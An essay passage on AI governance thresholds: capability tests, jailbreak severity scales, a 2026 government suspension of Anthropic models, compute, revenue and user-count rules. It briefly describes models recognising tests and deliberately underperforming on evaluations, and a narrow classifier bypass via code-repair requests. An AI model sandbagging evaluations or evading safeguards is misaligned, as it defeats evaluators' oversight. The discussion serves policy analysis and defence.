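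Vanschoren wants safety benchmarks partly because a model with unremarkable general abilities could still help with a nuclear attack or a cyberattack. But the proposal's first tier might exempt such a model before anyone ran the safety test that would expose the danger. A low minimum score would reduce this problem but require more testing.

It also isn't clear how the two results should combine. If a model had to fail both kinds of test, the rule wouldn't apply to a highly capable model that refused harmful requests, even if a jailbreak could undo the refusals. If failing either were enough, the rule might cover a great many models. Vanschoren reports that many models had a failure rate above 10% on AI Luminate, a set of safety tests covering 12 risks. For the gravest dangers, it seems better to require safeguards based on capability alone and to use the safety tests to judge whether those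 safeguards work.

In 2025, tests for cyberattacks were fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage. In one manipulation test, an AI model tries to persuade another model to hand over money. The result is weak evidence of how well the model would persuade a person.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Several developers' own frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, tie safeguards to a model's abilities. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 shows how such safeguards work in practice. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work, while Fable 5 had much stronger ones and was for general use.

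Fable's safeguards include *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic designed them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who narrowly gets past them usually gets help only with something innocent. With this safety margin, the classifiers sometimes block programmers' routine work too.

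Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it has started to draft a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria:

| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if |
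|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes the user far beyond what existing tools can do |
| Breadth | It works for many different kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes little effort or skill to turn into an attack |
| Discoverability | It is already widely known |

The number of users is not among the criteria, though the misuse formula suggests that it should affect the response. The same jailbreak is more urgent in a model open to hundreds of millions of people than in one that 100 vetted organisations use. The criteria could stay as they are if the developer considered the number of users when deciding how fast to act.

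### Where the tests can fail

A successful attack in a test shows that a model has an ability, but a failed attempt doesn't rule that ability out, because someone may later find a better way to prompt the model or connect it to better tools. Tests of safeguards have the same limitation. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company, the US and British governments and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Yet within three days of launch, the US government knew of a method, found by Amazon researchers, that got past the safeguards in a narrow way.

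The usual reply to the risk that tests will miss a dangerous ability is to add a margin of safety. If a model comes close to having such an ability, the developer can treat it as having it. Expert red-teaming and repeated testing after release also help. These measures can't eliminate the risk, but they make it less likely that an attacker will be the first to discover a missed ability.

Models may also recognise tests, as Williams and colleagues found with GPT-5.2. This damages tests of ability less than tests of behaviour, because a model that tries its best to break into a practice network reveals its skill even if it knows the network is fake. But the test will understate the model's ability if it does badly on purpose. Testers can look for this by training the model on a few similar tasks, since a sudden leap in its score would suggest that it already had the ability. They can also compare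 its test results with its ordinary work. A model that repairs subtle security flaws for customers but can't find obvious ones in a test deserves suspicion. A model that underperformed consistently could still pass both checks.

Companies may also want a low score if a high score brings duties. Vanschoren therefore calls for standard procedures and measures against gaming the tests. AI Luminate, for example, keeps some of its questions private so that developers can't train their models to pass.

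Test results also arrive late. By the time a finished model has passed or failed, its developer may have been using it internally for weeks, and thieves may have had a chance to steal it. Developers can test partly trained versions, and a regulator can use training compute as an early stand-in for capability, as Heim and Koessler propose.

Developers also often run the tests that their own product launches depend on. In an essay published on 11 June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders above a compute threshold, with government power to block unacceptable models. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui reply that this would suit Anthropic because the company already pays for much of this testing, so a legal duty would burden start-ups, universities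 and open-source developers more. Their suspicion about motives is reasonable, but the proposal could still be sound, since a high compute threshold would exempt most small developers.

Government testers have no product to sell, but they may have political reasons to withhold their findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Trump administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to pause public reports on the models it reviewed. If government testers can't publish their findings, the public has to trust the government instead of the company.

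Even perfect capability tests would miss many harms. Raman and colleagues warn that a focus on catastrophic misuse can distract from discrimination, the erosion of democratic norms and other damage from ordinary use. A test for dangerous abilities would not have caught the flattery in GPT-4o. This is a good reason to add other rules, but not to drop capability tests for weapons and cyberattacks.

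### The White House request on Mythos

In 2026 the US government repeatedly limited who could use powerful models because of what the models could do. The first known case was informal. On 29 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to around 120.

Security was one of the reported reasons. Officials also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the new customers without slowing down the government's own use, a concern unrelated to danger. A published rule would have required the government to say which reason counted, because a shortage of computing power and a risk of attack would justify different remedies.

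Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* objected that the White House had no specific legal authority to block a model and no concrete threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that might have worsened its already poor relations with the administration. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser and co-author of the company-based proposal described earlier, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

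### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed an order setting out a more formal approach on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring models' cyberattack and defence abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model's abilities make it a "covered frontier model".

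The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model still in development is covered. It also lets them give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer then choose together which partners get early access. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

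This rule is based on capability, although it is voluntary. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a benchmark measuring a dangerous ability is a sturdier basis for identifying models to review than training compute, which President Biden's 2023 order used. That seems right for cyberattacks. But the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make biological weapons but could not hack would not qualify. The 30 days are also counted back from a planned release to partners, so a developer that kept a model in-house would have no date to count from, although it could still ask for a review.

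Keeping the benchmark classified makes it harder for a company to train a model to the test. It also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the NSA has set a sensible threshold.

### The directive of 12 June

Ten days after an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department used a different power to require licences. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for every customer.

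The cause was the Amazon report. According to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Fable found several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code that demonstrated an attack. When Anthropic gave other models the same task, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

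On Anthropic's draft scale, then, the jailbreak would score low for capability gain and breadth. It might well score high for ease and discoverability, since asking a model to fix code takes no special skill. The draft doesn't explain how to combine the four scores, but a technique that adds no new capability shouldn't count as severe just because it is easy.

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. The company had a lot of money at stake, and it chose which comparisons to publish. But the government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders had little to compare with Anthropic's tests. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's view that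 Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

A better argument for the government is that one quick bypass made others more likely. If Fable's safeguards had failed more broadly, anyone with an account might have been able to use Mythos's abilities. A short suspension while experts checked would then have been a reasonable precaution, because nobody can undo an attack on a power grid. The suspension would have been easier to defend if the letter had stated the concern and set a date for reviewing the decision.

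The suspension also harmed security. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* describes a letter in which more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban because it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Many of the signatories were presumably customers with their own reasons to complain, but security teams do use these models to find flaws before attackers do, and a restriction on reach cuts them off along with everyone else.

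### How access returned

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covers more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners.

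The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Counting only customers, access changed like this:

| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Selected partners | General public |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | More than 100 approved US organisations | Nobody |
| 1 July | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding others | General public |

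Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The block rate is per attempt, so if it were exactly 99%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. This is why Anthropic also monitors for patterns of misuse. In the rare cases where an attempt gets through, it expects the answer to lack the detail an attacker needs.

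Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome an "uneasy truce". Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, assign staff to joint research and contribute computing power. It still wanted Congress to write the rules into law and apply them equally to all leading developers.

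### Whether narrower access made anyone safer

The government restricted Mythos's reach because of its capability. The misuse formula helps show when this approach makes sense. If 500 people at each of 100 approved organisations can use Mythos, M is 50,000, and with a q of one in ten million the chance of misuse is 0.5%. Opening it to hundreds of millions of people would make misuse practically certain.

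But Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable, so more of its users could misuse it if they wanted to. If that made q a hundred times as large, the chance of misuse among the 50,000 would be 39%. A short list of users is therefore not enough. The organisations also have to vet the people they let in and keep everyone else out.

The benefit is more doubtful for Fable. If other widely available models could do everything the jailbreak unlocked, as Anthropic's tests indicate, the shutdown hardly reduced the danger from that technique. It did protect against broader jailbreaks that nobody had found yet. The value of that protection depends on how likely such jailbreaks were, and neither side has published an estimate.

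Nationality was also a crude way to decide who should have access. The directive barred Anthropic's foreign engineers but not American criminals. The government may have had foreign intelligence services in mind. Semafor had reported American concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Banning particular organisations would have dealt with that concern without affecting most of the people the directive shut out.

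### The unpublished framework

In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that the administration had started deciding which companies could use new frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

The voluntary framework was ready by its deadline in early August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) added that only participating companies would receive the details. Critics told Nolan that the secrecy might give some companies a head start.

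The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The events of June support that view, because a developer that had watched the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's best models would hesitate to decline an invitation to cooperate.

The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers as an open question. The government could keep the test questions classified and still publish which capabilities count, the deadlines for a decision and how to appeal. Start-ups would then know when to ask for a review without learning how to pass the test.

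## Thresholds based on training compute and company size

A developer can work out whether a model crosses a compute threshold from two numbers. For most language models, a good approximation is

*training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For each token of text, the computer multiplies by every parameter and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

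Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
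|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Of the four models, only Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and none comes near the 10^26 FLOP threshold in American state laws. Training DeepSeek-V3, the basis of a chatbot that topped the app charts in early 2025, took about a third of the compute set by the EU threshold.

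Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. If a training run achieves 40% of full speed, 10,000 of these chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 13 weeks and 10^26 in about two and a half years. A data-centre operator can make this estimate without seeing the model, so a regulator doesn't have to rely on the developer's own figure.

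The two methods can differ in what they count as training. Developers pre-train a model on a huge body of text, then refine it with further training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because in 2024 the later stages usually added about 1% more compute, and at most about 14%. The EU counts the later stages too. The choice matters more now that developers use much more compute on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. A developer that used 6 × 10^25 FLOP on each stage would exceed a threshold of 10^26 only if both counted.

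### What each threshold triggers

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must meet the full set of systemic-risk duties unless it persuades the Commission that the model doesn't pose such a risk. The presumption applies regardless of the company's size.

The American threshold of 10^26 comes from President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since put it into their own laws, where crossing it triggers far fewer duties by itself. Under California's SB 53, according to the law firm ZwillGen, every developer above the threshold must publish a short report with each new or substantially changed model, covering matters such as its intended uses and supported languages. The developer must also report serious safety incidents. California generally allows 15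 days to report them and the other two states allow 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Most of the expensive duties apply only if the company also has more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The largest Llama 3.1 model therefore falls under the EU's presumption but triggers no requirements in the three states. The EU's lower threshold puts more weight on a crude measure, because so many duties depend on it, and it isn't necessarily better than the higher ones.

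### Compute as a first test

Heim and Koessler favor compute as a measure mainly because a developer can know it before release and can't easily game it. A developer can get around a test question by training on the answer, but one that uses less compute to stay below a threshold will usually get a weaker model. Researchers have also found regular relationships, known as *scaling laws*, between compute and how well a model predicts text. Models that predict text better tend to be more capable, which can make them more dangerous.

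Each step in that argument is weaker than the one before. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argues that training compute is a poor proxy for risk. Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next token, but they are much less useful for predicting when it will learn a particular skill, such as writing a working cyberattack. Hooker also points out that small models often beat much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B far outperforms Falcon 180B, which came out the year before.

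Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters as Meta's small model but used only about five times as much compute, because Meta trained its model on far more text. Parameter counts are a worse guide to capability than compute, so the example is slightly weaker evidence against compute thresholds than the difference in size suggests. But a compute threshold set between the two would still have covered Falcon, the weaker model, and not the stronger one.

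Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper "lacks nuance" about what compute thresholds are for. They accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk and propose using it only as a first filter. This seems right, because among models trained in the same year with similar methods, the one with ten times the compute is the obvious one to examine first. Hooker's best examples compare models from different years or made with different methods, which makes them a strong argument against leaving a threshold unchanged for long.

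Neither side can rely on compute to judge the risk of specialised models. A model trained only on biological sequences might use a hundredth of the EU's compute threshold and still help someone design a pathogen. Heim and Koessler leave such models to other rules, so their proposal protects against this risk only if those rules do.

### What has changed since 2024

Developers keep getting more from the same compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months (plausible range five to 14). At that rate, the requirement falls tenfold in about 27 months. A model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in August 2024 would take about 9 × 10^24 now, which is below even the EU's threshold. The estimate uses models up to 2023, so the current rate could differ, but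 nobody seems to think the improvement has stopped.

*Distillation* is a quicker way to get below a threshold. A developer has a large model produce answers and trains a smaller one to imitate them. If a model with 500 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token, it uses 10^24 FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on this text takes another 1.8 × 10^23. The total is about an eighth of the EU's threshold, even if training the large model took 20 times the threshold.

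The EU's recital on compute counts the generation of synthetic training text, but not the earlier training of the model that wrote it. The first version of New York's RAISE Act addressed this gap with a separate test for smaller models with abilities similar to larger ones. The test applied above $5 million in compute costs, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

Compute can still serve as an early warning despite both trends. A dangerous ability will probably appear first in a very large model, because smaller models with the same ability come later. By examining the large model, regulators may learn what small ones will be able to do a year or two afterwards. But they will have no power over the small ones unless they lower the threshold or use a different test.

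Third, models now do much of their computation after training. A *reasoning model* writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, and a developer can often improve the answer by letting it write more. None of that computation counts towards a training threshold. Heim and Koessler cite estimates from 2023 that improvements made after pre-training could raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by five to 20. A model trained with exactly 10^25 operations might then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, a range that includes the American threshold.

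Developers can also shift compute from one stage to another. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the better model. A regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have given priority to the weaker model.

### How many models will cross

While efficiency makes a threshold too high for some dangerous models, growth in computing power brings more and more models above it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many publicly released models will have crossed each line by the end of 2028:

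| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

If the counts grow at a steady rate between those two dates, about 65 models will exceed the EU threshold and 11 the American one at the end of 2026. The American threshold would then still cover only the best models from a handful of companies, while the EU's would already cover many that are far from the best.

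Kumar and Manning start from the total computing power available for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assume 30% to 40% of it goes into training released models, then divide that share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of the training compute in their data went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. If developers now put more of their computing power into running models, or concentrate it in fewer training runs, the forecast will be too high. It could also be too low, because the database they use leaves out models that few people cite or use.

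The number of regulated models will also differ from this count. Some of the counted models are Chinese models not offered in Europe or the United States, and some make only images or video. But companies that modify a large model may take on duties of their own.

A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models from growing. If the rule covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, the median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would be easier for a small agency to manage. But developers couldn't be sure in advance whether the rule would cover them, since a competitor might finish a larger run first. A model could also drop out of the rule because someone had trained a bigger one, even if it could still help people make biological weapons. A relative threshold suits a regulator who wants to see new abilities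 early, but a fixed threshold is better suited to duties that should last as long as the danger does.

### Why compute says nothing about users

A model's training compute is fixed once training ends. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that figure is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million do.

Running a model for users also takes compute, but these laws don't count it toward their thresholds. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 billion operations to process one token, so it would have to process about 47 trillion tokens to use as much compute as its training did. At 15 billion tokens a minute, the rate OpenAI reported for its APIs, that would take just over two days. A service that busy would use as much compute in a year as 150 or more such training runs.

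Counting the compute used to run a model wouldn't properly measure its reach either, because one research team running agents all night can use more compute than thousands of people asking for recipes.

### The $500 million line

The three state laws split developers above 10^26 into two groups by revenue:

| Law | Final version signed | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
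| New York's RAISE Act | 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |

In all three states, a developer with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue is a "large frontier developer" and must publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) describes New York's heavier duties in similar terms. Only Illinois also requires outside audits. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives the dates for Illinois, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes how closely the state's law follows the other two.

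The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

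The two tests select different companies. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $60 million, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $160 million with the same equipment. New York's original spending test would therefore have exempted almost no company that crossed the compute threshold. The revenue test exempts a company that has raised billions from investors but sells very little.

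Revenue is a practical measure because accountants already track it, and a company with $500 million in revenue can pay an auditor. But it is a very loose guide to how many people use a model, since a free chatbot can have an enormous number of users and a company selling to banks can earn $500 million from a few hundred customers. It is an even worse guide to danger. A supermarket chain that trained one large model would count as a large frontier developer because of its revenue from groceries.

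### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill introduced in July 2026 gives more weight to what a company spends on AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps 10^26 operations as the entry condition, counts later rounds of training, and sorts developers into three tiers. It combines a company's revenue and spending over the previous 36 months with those of its affiliates, so a developer can't avoid the rules by moving its AI work into a subsidiary.

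| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | A public report with each new model; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A public risk framework, an annual outside audit, registration, and regular reports on risks from internal use |
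| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. An auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The assessment of a very large developer goes further, because a licensed verifier judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier must alert the Commerce Department within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

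Development spending covers training, modification, security and evaluation, but not running a model for customers. A company that serves a very large number of people with someone else's model could therefore fall outside the bill. Because safety tests count toward the total, a company spending just under $1 billion could reach the threshold by testing more carefully.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes most of the harm from wide use. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If a chatbot made 280 vulnerable people worse off every week in separate conversations, none of the harm to those nearly 15,000 people a year would qualify.

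The number of users does matter under the verifier's standard, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that helps a billion people has far larger benefits than one that helps a thousand, so the same chance of a catastrophe could be acceptable for the first and unacceptable for the second. This is hard to reconcile with the misuse calculation, in which wider access makes a catastrophe more likely and calls for better safeguards.

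A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. Evidence that the models just above a threshold are harmless would be a good reason to raise it. But the compute threshold, which the three states took from an order written in 2023, may need to fall as training becomes more efficient. If the next dangerous model takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

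The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also describes a power that doesn't depend on company size. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Anthropic would have known the government's reasons in June 2026 if the bill had been law and the Commerce Department had been required to use it.

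### Where the bill stands

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties and shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July and is before two House committees. The sponsors present the tiers as a way to avoid burdening small companies. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin argues that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way."

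The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the text's targets. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that under a new outline from Trahan, the federal rules would be a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. The sponsors had not released the full new text by then. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

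If the new version passes, a company could count as large under California's rules and small under the federal ones. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $300 million of AI spending over three years would owe California a full risk framework but would be in the lowest federal tier. One with $60 million in total revenue and $2 billion of AI spending would not owe California that framework but would be in a higher federal tier.

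### Regulating the developer

The FRONTIER Act's spending tests resemble the proposal by Ball and Ramakrishnan, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in 2025. They suggested a threshold of $1 billion in research and development spending a year, while the bill's large tier begins at $1 billion over three years, about a third of that rate.

Supporters of regulating companies rather than individual models argue, in part, that much of the danger lies in how a company works. The same people guard the weights of all its models, and the same managers decide whether to release them. It can also become unclear which model a rule covers, because developers keep updating and combining models. OpenAI changed GPT-4o repeatedly under the same name, but it was always clear which company was responsible.

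A threshold based on development spending is also better suited to the technical changes since 2024. If a developer moves $500 million from pre-training to experiments with reasoning, its pre-training compute falls but its development spending stays the same. A spending threshold could also cover the company that trains a model only to trade on the financial markets, since its spending doesn't depend on having customers.

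The FRONTIER Act gets only some of these advantages because it keeps compute as the entry condition. A company could spend $20 billion on a system made of many models, each trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, without falling into any tier. Ball and Ramakrishnan's simpler test would cover that company. Unless regulators defined "advanced AI" carefully, it would presumably also cover some companies that spend heavily on AI without building anything dangerous, such as a carmaker working on self-driving.

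### A dangerous model from a small company

One objection to any size test is that a small company may build a dangerous model. According to the findings of a separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly, models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and more legislation may be needed then.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million, so a company could complete six in three years and still spend less than the $1 billion at which the FRONTIER Act's second tier begins. The company would have to publish a report on each model and disclose serious incidents. It would not need a framework for protecting the weights from theft, although weights are probably easier to steal from a small company.

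An earlier draft of the bill, from June 2026, counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A start-up with no sales could have trained the world's most powerful model without any of those duties. The July version improved on this by removing the revenue condition from the lowest tier.

Whether small developers should do more depends on what the safeguard costs and what it prevents. For ordinary harms, a safeguard with a fixed cost of $10 million a year may need a million users to be worthwhile. For a catastrophe, the calculation doesn't depend on the number of users or the size of the company. If the catastrophe would do $1 billion of damage, the same safeguard is worth its cost once it lowers the yearly chance by one percentage point. If the damage would be $100 billion, a reduction of a hundredth of a percentage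 point is enough.

Company size may still affect the probability of harm, because a company with a small research budget is less likely to be the first to reach a new and dangerous ability. This is the best argument for the spending test, but it concerns only likelihood, and distillation weakens it every year. It would be safer to require every developer above the compute line to secure its weights and test for the gravest dangers, with free government testing for those that can't pay. Any company that can spend $160 million on computing can also afford to secure its weights. Audits and paperwork would apply only to large companies.

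### Anthropic's proposal and the start-up objection

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal combines these tests. It sets a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is the same as the EU's and a tenth of the states', and adds tests of the developer's revenue and spending. David Sacks, a technology investor who has served as President Trump's AI adviser, objected that the 10^25 threshold would cover start-ups.

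He is right about the compute threshold taken alone. At the same prices as before, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million, which a start-up can raise in one funding round. The cost will fall further as chips become better value, and Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028.

The revenue and spending tests remove much of Sacks's objection if a company has to meet them as well as the compute threshold. A start-up with $5 million in sales that had spent $16 million on one model would then be exempt under any test like those in the FRONTIER Act. If crossing any one threshold were enough, the tests would only bring in more companies, and the objection would still apply.

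Combining the thresholds is also a reason to prefer the lower compute threshold. If the company-size thresholds protect small firms, the compute threshold doesn't have to, so it can be low enough to cover an efficient model from a rich developer. This might matter for a model like GPT-5. Start-ups with billions from investors would still be covered, but it's hard to see why a company should avoid an outside test because it is young.

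Anthropic later drafted legislation, and Politico published the confidential bill on 16 October. According to an article in The Next Web that month, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would not need a licence under the bill, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. The FRONTIER Act, already before Congress, would license its verifiers and let the Commerce Department issue an order first and defend it afterwards. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill the weaker of the two.

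Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of its bill that would override state laws. For start-ups, the most important provision combines the compute threshold with company-size tests. If the threshold were 10^25 operations and there were no company-size tests, a firm could come under the law after spending $16 million on one model. At 10^26, it would have to spend about ten times as much.

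## Thresholds based on the number of users

Neither training compute nor revenue shows how many people use a model, so some laws base requirements on the number of users. These include the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and search engines, and China's new rules for AI companions. The EU's AI Act also lists user numbers among its criteria.

### The EU's threshold of 45 million

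The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Operators publish their user numbers at least every six months. The European Commission can designate a service that has reached the threshold, and the duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company.

OpenAI publishes a user figure only for ChatGPT's search feature. The counts below come, in order, from Search Engine Land, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), Search Engine Journal, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page, which has the latest count.

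| Six months to | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 times |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 times |
| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 times |
| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 times |

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI must comply by January 2027. Some press reports gave the deadline as the end of November, but that is only three months after the designation, and OpenAI has four months to comply.

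OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT spreads illegal content or harms minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections or public security. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* adds that the company must pay for a yearly independent audit and set up a compliance team separate from the rest of its operations. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual revenue. Designation doesn't mean OpenAI has done anything wrong.

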